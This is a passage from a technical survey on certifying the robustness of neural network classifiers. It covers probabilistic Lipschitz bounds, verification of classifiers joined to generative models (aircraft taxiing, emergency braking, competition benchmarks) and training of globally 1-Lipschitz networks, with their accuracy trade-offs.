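Tighter enclosures are the easiest improvement. Replacing intervals with zonotopes inside the generator would delay the point at which the image box fills the pixel space, and Shi and colleagues' linear bounds could replace the interval Jacobian. Neither changes the mass calculation, but using fewer latent coordinates would reduce the number of boxes needed. With five coordinates, holding half the latent probability mass takes at least about 160,000 boxes of half-width 0.1, which is feasible. With 20 coordinates, the minimum is about $5\times10^{21}$.

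The search must also cover pairs whose images come from different boxes. For two neighbouring boxes, we can bound the slope of $f$ over a convex region that contains both sets of images. In the V example, $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the triangle around the two arms, so this bound covers all the pairs that the separate boxes missed. For boxes whose images are far apart, output ranges may be enough. If the scores of the two sets differ by at most 3 and the images are at least 0.5 apart, the Lipschitz inequality holds with $k=6$, and no Jacobian is needed. The drawback is that $N$ boxes form about $N^2/2$ pairs of boxes.

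The certificate can also be stated for one random image instead of two. To do this, we extend the image box $X$ by $\rho$ in every pixel direction and compute the bound $k_U$ on the extended box. If the classifier gives one label throughout $X$ with a margin of at least $m$, every image generated from $B$ keeps its label under any pixel change smaller than both $\rho$ and $m/(\sqrt2\,k_U)$. A random image has this protection with probability at least $P(B)$, and the masses of disjoint boxes add up. With $N$ equal boxes, the total is 1 instead of $1/N$. This certificate also covers altered images that the generator cannot produce, which probabilistic Lipschitzness does not cover. It still requires enough boxes to hold most of the prior's mass.

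Work on other probabilistic properties has solved the problem of bounding a ratio. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use branch and bound to prove that some boxes of inputs satisfy a property and that others violate it. This gives both a lower and an upper bound on the property's probability. With both, they can soundly bound a ratio of probabilities, such as the rate at which a network approves disadvantaged applicants divided by the rate for advantaged ones.

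Boetius and colleagues' method verified a set of robustness properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Probabilistic Lipschitzness also seems to fit their format, if the input is a pair of latent vectors. For PROLIP's generators, that input would have 200 dimensions, and Boetius and colleagues point out that the general problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Mirman and colleagues' ApproxLine also gives guaranteed bounds on probabilities, but only along a line segment. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) continues this line of work with two new approximations for analysing networks under a distribution of inputs.

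No published work appears to have completed the PROLIP search. Later users of the property rely on sampling instead. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, show that common explanation tools tend to give similar explanations for similar inputs when the classifier has this property. They estimate the probability from pairs of data points and set $r$ to the median distance between training points. About half of all pairs are then within distance $r$, so the stopping rule in the PROLIP sketch would fail for any $\varepsilon$ below a half.

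Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, also sample images from a generative model, but compare each image with random alterations of itself. They count an image as robust if the share of alterations that cause an error is below a chosen threshold, and estimate what fraction of images are robust. For errors too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, they repeatedly keep and copy the alterations that come closest to causing one. To save time, they use this procedure to correct a faster estimate based on a normal distribution. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ images are enough to estimate the fraction within $\varepsilon$ with high confidence, though this guarantee does not cover errors in the faster estimate. If the threshold is above zero, an image counted as robust can still have adversarial examples.

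Sampling can test probabilistic Lipschitzness itself with little computation. It involves drawing close pairs from the generator, running the classifier on both images and checking the inequality, without computing a Jacobian or an enclosure. If 459 independent close pairs all pass, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of close pairs fail. The required number of pairs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of latent coordinates.

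Finding close pairs may be the main difficulty. If images were latent vectors with 100 coordinates, two random draws would lie within distance 1 of each other with probability about $10^{-95}$, so discarding distant pairs would leave almost no pairs. A larger $r$ avoids this but makes the property less local.

Boetius and colleagues prefer guaranteed bounds over confidence intervals for high-risk uses, which is reasonable where guaranteed bounds are available. But probabilistic Lipschitzness already allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of close pairs to fail, so a further 1% chance that the estimate is wrong seems acceptable when the alternative is a proof that covers almost no pairs.

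## Verifying the label directly on the joined networks

To check only whether the classifier $f$ gives the right label to every image generated from a latent box, one can connect the output of the generator $g$ to the input of $f$ and run an ordinary verifier on the combined network, which maps latent vectors to scores. This avoids computing a Lipschitz constant, which is an indirect way to prove that a label stays the same. ApproxLine and VeriFlow work this way.

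### What the verifier has to prove

For a latent box $B$ and a correct label $y$, the claim is that

$$f_y(g(z))-f_j(g(z))>0$$

for every $z$ in $B$ and every other class $j$. The verifier computes a lower bound on the left side, and a positive bound proves the claim. If it finds a latent vector that makes the left side negative, that vector is a counterexample, and $g$ turns it into an image that a person can look at. If neither happens, the verifier continues by branch and bound, on latent coordinates or on ReLUs, until it runs out of time.

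To see what this gains, keep the V-shaped generator $g(z)=(z,|z|)$ but change the sign of the steep term in the classifier:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.1).$$

Positive values of $f$ again mean class A. The ReLU is off all along the V, so $f(g(z))=z$, and every image from the latent interval $[0.5,1]$ belongs to class A. A method that first computes an image box cannot prove this, because the box $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$ contains $(1,0.5)$, where $f$ is $-3$ and the label is no longer A. On the joined network, a zonotope keeps both pixels equal to $0.75+0.25\varepsilon_1$. The ReLU's input is then exactly $-0.1$ and the score lies between 0.5 and 1, so a single pass proves the label.

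Splitting the latent region also removes the double exposure, because the verifier can then enclose the two poses of a face separately.

The proof covers only images that $g$ produces. In the example, darkening the second pixel of $g(1)=(1,1)$ to below 0.8 changes the label to class B, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The proof also gives no rate of change, so it doesn't apply to neighbouring regions or stricter thresholds, and each new property needs a new verification run.

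The problem remains NP-complete, but a verifier can often split a box over four or five latent coordinates into many pieces, which is computationally infeasible for a box over 784 pixels.

### An aircraft taxiing controller

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network takes an 8 by 16 greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

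A verifier needs an exactly defined set of inputs, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway from three metres left of its centre line. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a conditional GAN whose generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two latent coordinates, and returns a matching image. The latent coordinates account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The joined network has these four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and people naturally state safety requirements in terms of position and heading.

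The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A convolutional generator produced good images, but most verifiers at the time needed a plain ReLU network, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the convolutional one. The proof has four steps.

1. Cut the range of positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, 16,384 in total.
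2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent vectors. The verifier does this by branch and bound with zonotopes, to a tolerance of 0.0001.
3. Use the equations of motion to list the cells that the aircraft might occupy one time step later.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to see where the aircraft can end up.

This allows the latent vector to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the proof covers every sequence of generated images, including ones that would not occur on a real runway.

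The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided starting points on the runway are near its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft provably reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

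These guarantees hold for latent coordinates between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, whereas training used the range from $-1$ to $1$. The smaller square holds 64% of the prior's mass. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range because the generator often produced visibly flawed images near the edges. They found that narrowing it hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training images.

### Unrolling the control loop

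Small errors in each step of such a proof accumulate over time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traced the looseness in Katz and colleagues' method to two causes.

One cause is that the method treats the state and the steering angle as independent within a cell. It combines the largest heading error in the cell with the largest steering angle, although the controller tends to give that angle to aircraft with the smallest heading error. The other cause is that after each time step the method rounds the set of possible states up to all the grid cells it touches, which adds states that the aircraft cannot reach.

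Cai and colleagues add the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier can account for how the steering angle depends on the state. They then chain several copies of the generator, controller and equations, with fresh latent inputs for each copy, and round to whole cells only at the end of the chain. This gave much smaller sets on the taxiing problem.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set near the centre line |
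|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 |
| Equations of motion included | 40 | 383 |
| Two steps chained together | 25 | 240 |

The difference mattered more for an emergency braking system, which must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. Each cell covers 0.6 metres, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels only 0.015 metres in one step, but rounding can move it forward by a whole cell. Over repeated steps, rounding eventually moves even a nearly stationary car into the obstacle.

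With a convolutional controller, verifying one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Chaining two steps proved 384 safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations showed that 3,463 of the remaining cells were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. Longer chains took too long to verify.

Cai and colleagues also ran the controller five times per second instead of twenty. The car braked slightly worse but moved further between roundings, and only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided. Designing the controller with verification in mind helped more than one would expect from the effect of adding a third step to the chain.

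Cai and colleagues also verified a version with 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. By chaining three steps, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided. In all the braking results, however, each of the four latent coordinates can vary by only 0.01 in either direction. They list wider latent ranges among the extensions that would need faster verification.

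### Learned shifts and sigmoid outputs

Katz and colleagues avoided smooth activations by training a ReLU generator, but most image generators end in a sigmoid or tanh layer. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) presents a verification method that lets the generator keep this layer.

Their generator is a conditional VAE that takes a clean image and a latent vector and returns an altered version of the image, for example with fog or with the digit slanted. For each image $x$, a further network supplies a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ in latent space. The question is whether the classifier keeps its label on every image

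$$g\big(x,\;\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|z\|\le\delta,$$

where $\sigma(x)$ scales each of the eight coordinates of $z$ separately. A larger $\delta$ allows a larger departure from the typical alteration.

A generator of handwritten digits has 784 sigmoids in its last layer, one per pixel. Describing every sigmoid precisely from the start makes the problem too slow to solve, so Wu and colleagues add detail only where a proof has failed without it.

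1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier Marabou.
2. If Marabou proves the label, stop, because the enclosures include everything the real network can do.
3. If Marabou returns a counterexample, check it against the real sigmoids. If they agree, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise, add a bent line that touches the true curve at the problematic input and excludes the false output, then run Marabou again.

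Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges over $[-2,2]$. At input 0, the sigmoid equals 0.5, but the usual straight upper bound is about 0.53, so Marabou might return a counterexample in which the sigmoid outputs 0.52 there. A bent line through $(0,0.5)$, with slope 0.19 to the left and 0.25 to the right, lies on or above the sigmoid throughout the range and rules out that output. The first round adds at most 30 such lines, and the limit doubles in each later round.

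Wu and colleagues measured the largest $\delta$ for which they could prove the label within 20 minutes, averaged over 100 images. The following results are for one pair of networks on each dataset.

| Method | Slanted digits | Photographs with fog |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line bounds, no splitting | 0.104 | 0.219 |
| Splitting on ReLUs, straight-line bounds on sigmoids | 0.139 | 0.273 |
| Splitting on ReLUs, with added bent lines | 0.157 | 0.287 |

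Across all ten pairs, the bent lines increased the average radius by 5% to 13% over splitting alone. Adding several line segments to every sigmoid at the start gave smaller radii than adding them on demand.

The certified regions are still tiny compared with the shifts the generator learned. A box of half-width 0.157 in eight dimensions holds less than a ten-millionth of the Gaussian prior's mass, and a ball of that radius holds even less. The networks are also small. The digit generators have one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units, and the largest digit classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64.

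At $\delta=0.1$, Wu and colleagues certified 99 of 100 digits against brightness changes and 76 against slanting. At $\delta=0.5$, they certified 89 against brightness changes and none against slanting. Some of the failures may be timeouts rather than classifier errors, so these counts are lower bounds on robustness.

They also compared training methods on slanted digits. They could certify 62.4% of digits at $\delta=0.1$ after ordinary training and 86.6% after training on images from the learned shift. Two methods that did not use the shift had almost the same accuracy on the generator's slanted digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%, a difference that testing accuracy on generated images would not have shown.

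### Skipping the decoder

The cost of verifying the generator along with the classifier grows quickly as the generator gets better. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), avoid most of it by removing the decoder from the proof. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a family that includes VAEs and GANs.)

They split the classifier into early layers, which turn the image into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into a label. They attach a small invertible network after the early layers to map the features to latent vectors. To check a latent region, the verifier runs this small network backwards to recover the features and then runs the late layers. A decoder is still used in training and to turn counterexamples into images, but the verifier never has to analyse it.

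Hanspal and Lomuscio compared this with the ordinary joined network on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. In each of 100 problems, they checked whether the label stays the same along a latent segment between two views of a face.

| What the verifier analyses | Activations | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
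| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverse network and late layers, 32 latent coordinates | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverse network and late layers, 392 latent coordinates | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image architecture, produced the most realistic images of the three decoders, but the verifier could not prove any labels with it.

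The gain in speed is clear, but the larger number of proofs is harder to interpret because the methods check different sets. The joined-network method checks images from the decoder, and a classifier that handles the original photograph correctly may misclassify a blurred version. The shorter method checks lists of features, some of which may not come from any image. Its proofs also depend on the classifier's early layers, which help define the latent space. If those layers discard a visible difference between two images, the method treats the images as identical.

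Verifying regions with many free coordinates, rather than segments, remained very hard. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent coordinates vary at once, the largest half-width they could verify was 0.01, and they succeeded on fewer than 10% of the problems at that half-width.

### GCERT: one change, one segment

Segments are much easier to verify than boxes, so it would help if each meaningful change to an image followed a single straight line in latent space. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su retrain generators to have this property. Their system, GCERT, has two requirements.

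One requirement is independence, meaning that moving along a chosen direction changes one property and no others. To find such directions, GCERT computes the generator's Jacobian $J$ at the latent vector and splits $J^\top J$ into a low-rank matrix plus noise. The low-rank part's singular vectors are perpendicular, and each gives one direction of change. The method found about 35 directions for high-resolution faces, but only two to four for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To change only the eyes, GCERT takes a direction that alters them and projects it onto directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged.

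The other requirement, continuity, is a two-sided condition on the generator:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\|z-z'\|\;\le\; d\big(g(z),g(z')\big)\;\le\; C\,\|z-z'\|.$$

The right side is a Lipschitz bound, which prevents sudden jumps. The left side prevents distinct latent vectors from producing the same image. It resembles the lower bound $c$ needed to convert a latent radius into a pixel radius, but it does not give that conversion, because $d$ here stands for difference in meaning and GCERT has no formula for that difference.

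GCERT encourages continuity with an extra training penalty. It draws two latent vectors and a third one a fraction $\lambda$ of the way between them, and penalises the distance between the third image and

$$(1-\lambda)\,g(z_0)+\lambda\,g(z_1).$$

(The printed formula has a sign error that would make the penalty nonzero at the start of the segment.) This weighted average is again a double exposure, so for two distant poses the penalty is lower for a cross-fade than for a turning head. Only the original training loss, which rewards realistic images, counteracts this.

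The penalty does not guarantee the two-sided condition. Yuan, Wang and Su estimate $C$ from 10,000 inputs and get values between 2 and 5, but this estimate can miss the worst pair. The left inequality also cannot hold in every direction, because GCERT's local edits rely on latent directions that leave part or all of the image unchanged. It can at most hold along the directions GCERT uses for its segments.

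These gaps affect the stronger claim that a segment contains exactly the rotated versions of a digit, or the versions of a face as its eyes close, but not the label proof for the images on the segment. Even a generator that met the condition perfectly might leave out some real rotations.

GCERT used the exact line-tracing method ExactLine to measure how far a digit could rotate before the classifier changed its label. The average was 41.1 degrees for a network with three fully connected layers and 72.3 degrees for one with six layers, four of them convolutional. Training the six-layer network on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits raised its average to 90.0 degrees, a round figure that suggests the test went no further. Each analysis took less than four seconds. GCERT makes exact tracing possible by replacing the generator's final sigmoid or tanh with ReLUs that keep pixels in range, whereas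 Wu and colleagues refine bounds on the smooth curve.

Larger images required less exact methods. On 500 road scenes of 256 by 128 pixels, a zonotope-type verifier proved that a driving network kept its steering decision for 97.5% of scenes in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain. The shares were 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. Since this verifier is incomplete, some of the remaining scenes may also be safe.

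### Reading a counterexample

A failed label proof often returns a latent vector that the user can decode to help find the cause, whereas a failed Lipschitz certificate gives only a bound that is too large.

If the decoded image is a plausible "7" that the classifier labels "1", the classifier is at fault, and the image can go into its training data. If the image is unrecognizable, the generator is at fault, and Wu and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for it. Katz and colleagues found the flawed images at the edge of their latent space by examining their first verification results.

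The latent vector can also fail to be a real counterexample. Wu and colleagues' procedure catches false counterexamples caused by loose bounds on the sigmoids. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's method, the decoder only approximately reverses the encoder, so the decoded image may not fool the full classifier. Decoded counterexamples fooled it 34% of the time on faces, 70% on clothing and 85% on traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed vectors raised these shares to 100%, 96% and 92%. Anyone using a counterexample should therefore test it on the original classifier first.

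### The competition benchmark

Since 2020, developers have compared their verification tools each year on shared problems. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe cGAN, a benchmark that consists entirely of joined networks. Cai, Bak and Ali Arjomandbigdeli proposed the benchmark.

Its generator takes a distance and four latent coordinates and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance from the camera. A second network takes the picture and estimates the distance. The verifier has to prove that if the five inputs stay in small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. The pictures are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the networks include convolutional and transformer designs with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Another benchmark in the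 same competition, LinearizeNN, uses Katz and colleagues' taxiing network and has about 203,000 parameters.

The cGAN benchmark was in the regular track, so at least half of the participating teams had voted to include it. Five of the seven ranked tools entered it: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, NNV and nnenum. The first three placed first, second and third in the overall competition. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, and Cai and colleagues used it for their braking system.

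The people who propose a benchmark set a time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. A correct proof or valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −150. The 2026 competition again included a benchmark of this kind.

The range of sizes shows how much verification has scaled since Katz and colleagues had to shrink their generator to four plain layers. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Narrow input ranges fix many ReLUs as active or inactive in advance, and all these networks have only five inputs, compared with 100 latent coordinates in the GANs that Mangal and colleagues used. The property is also easy to misread. The generator and the distance-estimating network come from the same training process, so a proof shows that they are consistent with each other, but both could be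 wrong about a real photograph.

### Choosing between the two approaches

Direct verification is better when the requirement concerns a fixed label or output range on a known region, and that region is a segment or a box with a few coordinates. Controllers fit this description well. For the taxiing aircraft, the requirement concerns the range of steering angles in each cell, and a Lipschitz constant would give a wider range because it assumes that the angle changes at the maximum rate in every direction. Direct verification is also better while a classifier is in development, because it produces counterexamples that are useful for retraining.

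A Lipschitz bound is better when the region contains many images and each needs its own radius, or when the images to certify are not known in advance, because one bound applies to every image in the box. It is also the natural choice when the requirement limits how fast the output can change, for instance that a small change in an image must not change a risk score by more than a small amount.

If someone might alter pixels after the image leaves the camera, a proof about generated images is not enough. One remedy is to add the pixel changes to the joined network as extra inputs and have the verifier check $f(g(z)+\delta)$ for every $z$ in the latent box and every small $\delta$. Katz and colleagues proposed combining latent and pixel changes as future work. For digits this adds 784 inputs, which makes splitting the input region impractical, but verifiers can split on ReLUs instead. The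 2025 competition included ordinary image classifiers with 3,072 inputs.

The other remedy is to combine the two methods. The certificate for one random image, described among the possible repairs to PROLIP, requires a margin that holds throughout the image box. A direct verifier can replace this margin with the smallest margin over only the generated images, which is at least as large. The Lipschitz bound must still hold on the extended image box.

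In the example at the start of this section, the direct proof gives a smallest gap of 0.5 for $z$ in $[0.5,1]$, and the global constant of $f$ is $\sqrt{181}\approx13.5$. Every image from the interval therefore has a certified radius of $0.5/13.5\approx0.037$. The image box alone could not certify the whole interval, because the gap falls to $-3$ inside the box.

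## Global Lipschitz certification and what it trades away

In the example at the end of the previous section, each image got a certified radius of only 0.037 because the classifier's global Lipschitz constant was 13.5. One remedy is to bound the classifier on a smaller region. Global certification instead trains the classifier to keep its constant small over all possible inputs. This removes the need to enclose a region or bound a generator, and a single run of the network gives the margin certificate for any image.

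### Making the product of norms tight

The global constant is the product of the layers' norms, the same bound that gave 36 million for AlexNet. For an ordinary network this product is loose because successive layers rarely stretch the same change by their maximum amounts, and ReLUs block some changes altogether.

An orthogonal weight matrix rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves the length of every vector. A chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is exactly the product of their norms. Most designers therefore make each layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. To certify a radius of 0.141, such a network needs a margin of $\sqrt2\times0.141\approx0.20$.

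ReLUs lose this tightness because they erase any change to a negative input. A common replacement, MaxMin, only reorders its two inputs, putting the larger first. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an activation that returns both the cosine and sine of its input. Its derivative has length $\sqrt{\sin^2 x+\cos^2 x}=1$ everywhere. With this activation, the plain product of norms gave a lower training loss than four more elaborate designs at most of the Lipschitz limits tested.

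### Three ways to constrain a layer

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters. The simplest is a penalty in the training loss, such as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W-I$ times $\beta/2$. It is zero only if the columns of $W$ are orthonormal. A penalty fits into any training procedure, but it only pulls the weights towards orthogonality, so one still has to compute the final norms. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) reports poor results from penalising the Lipschitz constant of text classifiers. The networks either gave nearly the same answer to everything, with 55.7% accuracy on a two-class task, or had almost no certified accuracy. Building the constraint into the layers worked better.

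The second approach uses a formula that turns free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, take any tall matrix $V$ with independent columns and set

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

This reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. For $V=(1,1)^\top$, it maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,-x_1)$, which has the same length. For convolutions, the formula applies separately at each spatial frequency. Some earlier formulas needed iterative approximations, whose errors could break the 1-Lipschitz property.

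The third approach changes the training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by $\exp(A)$ at every step, where $A^\top=-A$. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. Training steps are small, so the first few terms of the series $I+A+A^2/2+\dots$ approximate $\exp(A)$ accurately enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

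No such training step is known for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt avoids convolutions. It shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions, then mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts do not change distances. Shifting a quarter of the channels gave 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for shifting none and 79.0% for shifting all of them.

### Losses that widen the margin

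If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny margins, its certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. Ordinary training can widen the margins by scaling up the weights, but this raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, yet the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

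The usual solution is to put a target radius $\varepsilon$ into the training loss. GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified". If $y$ is the winning class, the extra class has the score

$$\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon .$$

The cat example from the first section has scores of 7.1, 4.3 and 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 10. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the extra class scores 5.7, so "cat" still wins and the radius is certified. For $\varepsilon=0.25$ the extra class scores 7.8 and wins, so the radius is not certified. Training the network to score the correct class above all others, including the extra one, pushes the margin past $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$.

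Other losses subtract an offset, typically also $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, from the correct class's score during training. Many include a temperature that softens the comparison between classes. According to Brau and colleagues, raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have wide margins on all its training images. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images whose margins are already wide. On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. A loss that rewards wider margins without limit reached 0.275, and its radii varied more between images.

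### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The most common $\ell_2$ radius for photographs is 36/255, or about 0.141. A perturbation of this size can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

| Dataset | Network and parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
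|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
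| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network, and ImageNet is a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. LipNeXt's results appear to be the highest published for Lipschitz networks at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for radius 1 on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. It certified 22.4% of images, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%.

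On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers added nothing. On CIFAR-10, scaling up further without extra data improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model fixed this. Global certification can therefore benefit from a generator too, and although a poor generator can make the network less accurate, it cannot make a certificate false.

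Randomized smoothing is the main alternative to Lipschitz methods for $\ell_2$ certificates, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls both state of the art. *Position* (2025) describes Lipschitz methods as up to ten times faster, but less flexible about architecture and often limited to smaller radii. Smoothing runs the network thousands of times per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being false, typically below 0.1% according to Hu and colleagues.

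Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, but software can still compute them incorrectly. Power iteration, the standard algorithm for a matrix norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of GloRo's code found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although more digits had adversarial examples within that radius than the code left uncertified.

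Rounding can also produce false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates that would be correct in exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can produce such failures for ordinary test images. To prevent them, Murray bounds the rounding error separately over the whole ball of altered images.

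Small errors in the weights also compound with depth. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks applies three orthogonal matrices. If low-precision training left each matrix with a norm of 1.001, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.10, and the claimed radii could be up to about 10% too large. Computing upper bounds on the norms after training avoids this.

### What the constraint costs

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which compares CIFAR-10 classifiers that share an architecture of six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Standard training reached 87.5% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. GloRo training reached 70.7% clean accuracy and 49.3% certified accuracy. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised these figures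 to 77.0% and 58.4%, so the ReLU activations caused a good part of the accuracy loss.

The loss in clean accuracy is larger on harder data and at larger radii. LipNeXt's 57.0% on ImageNet is far below the 80% or more that ordinary classifiers reach with under 100 million parameters. Training the same architecture for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 16 points.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a penalty on sampled pairs of inputs. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on handwritten digits, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on a subset of ImageNet. This evidence is indirect because the penalty does not bound the network's true Lipschitz constant. *CTBENCH* (2024) likewise finds that, in $\ell_\infty$ training with interval bounds, the best certified networks at small radii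 are the least regularised, though loosening the constraint carelessly can reduce certified accuracy at larger radii.

A global constraint restricts the network even where no data lie, which is a natural explanation for the trade-off, but in principle this extra restriction does not limit the scores a classifier can give on the data. By Kirszbraun's theorem, any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance on a set of images extends to the whole pixel space with the same constant. A classifier with a small on-manifold constant therefore has a counterpart with the same scores on the manifold and the same constant over the whole pixel space. In the example at the end of the previous section, dropping the steep term leaves the score $x_1$, which agrees with the old score on every generated image. The global constant falls from 13.5 to 1, and the certified radius rises from 0.037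 to 0.5.

Whether a network with constrained layers can represent such a function is a separate question. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that limits on each layer's norm can restrict the ability of ReLU networks to represent even the absolute value function. These networks can still approximate it arbitrarily closely. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that suitably designed residual networks, in which layers add to their input instead of replacing it, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proves that plain ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, regardless of its number of outputs.

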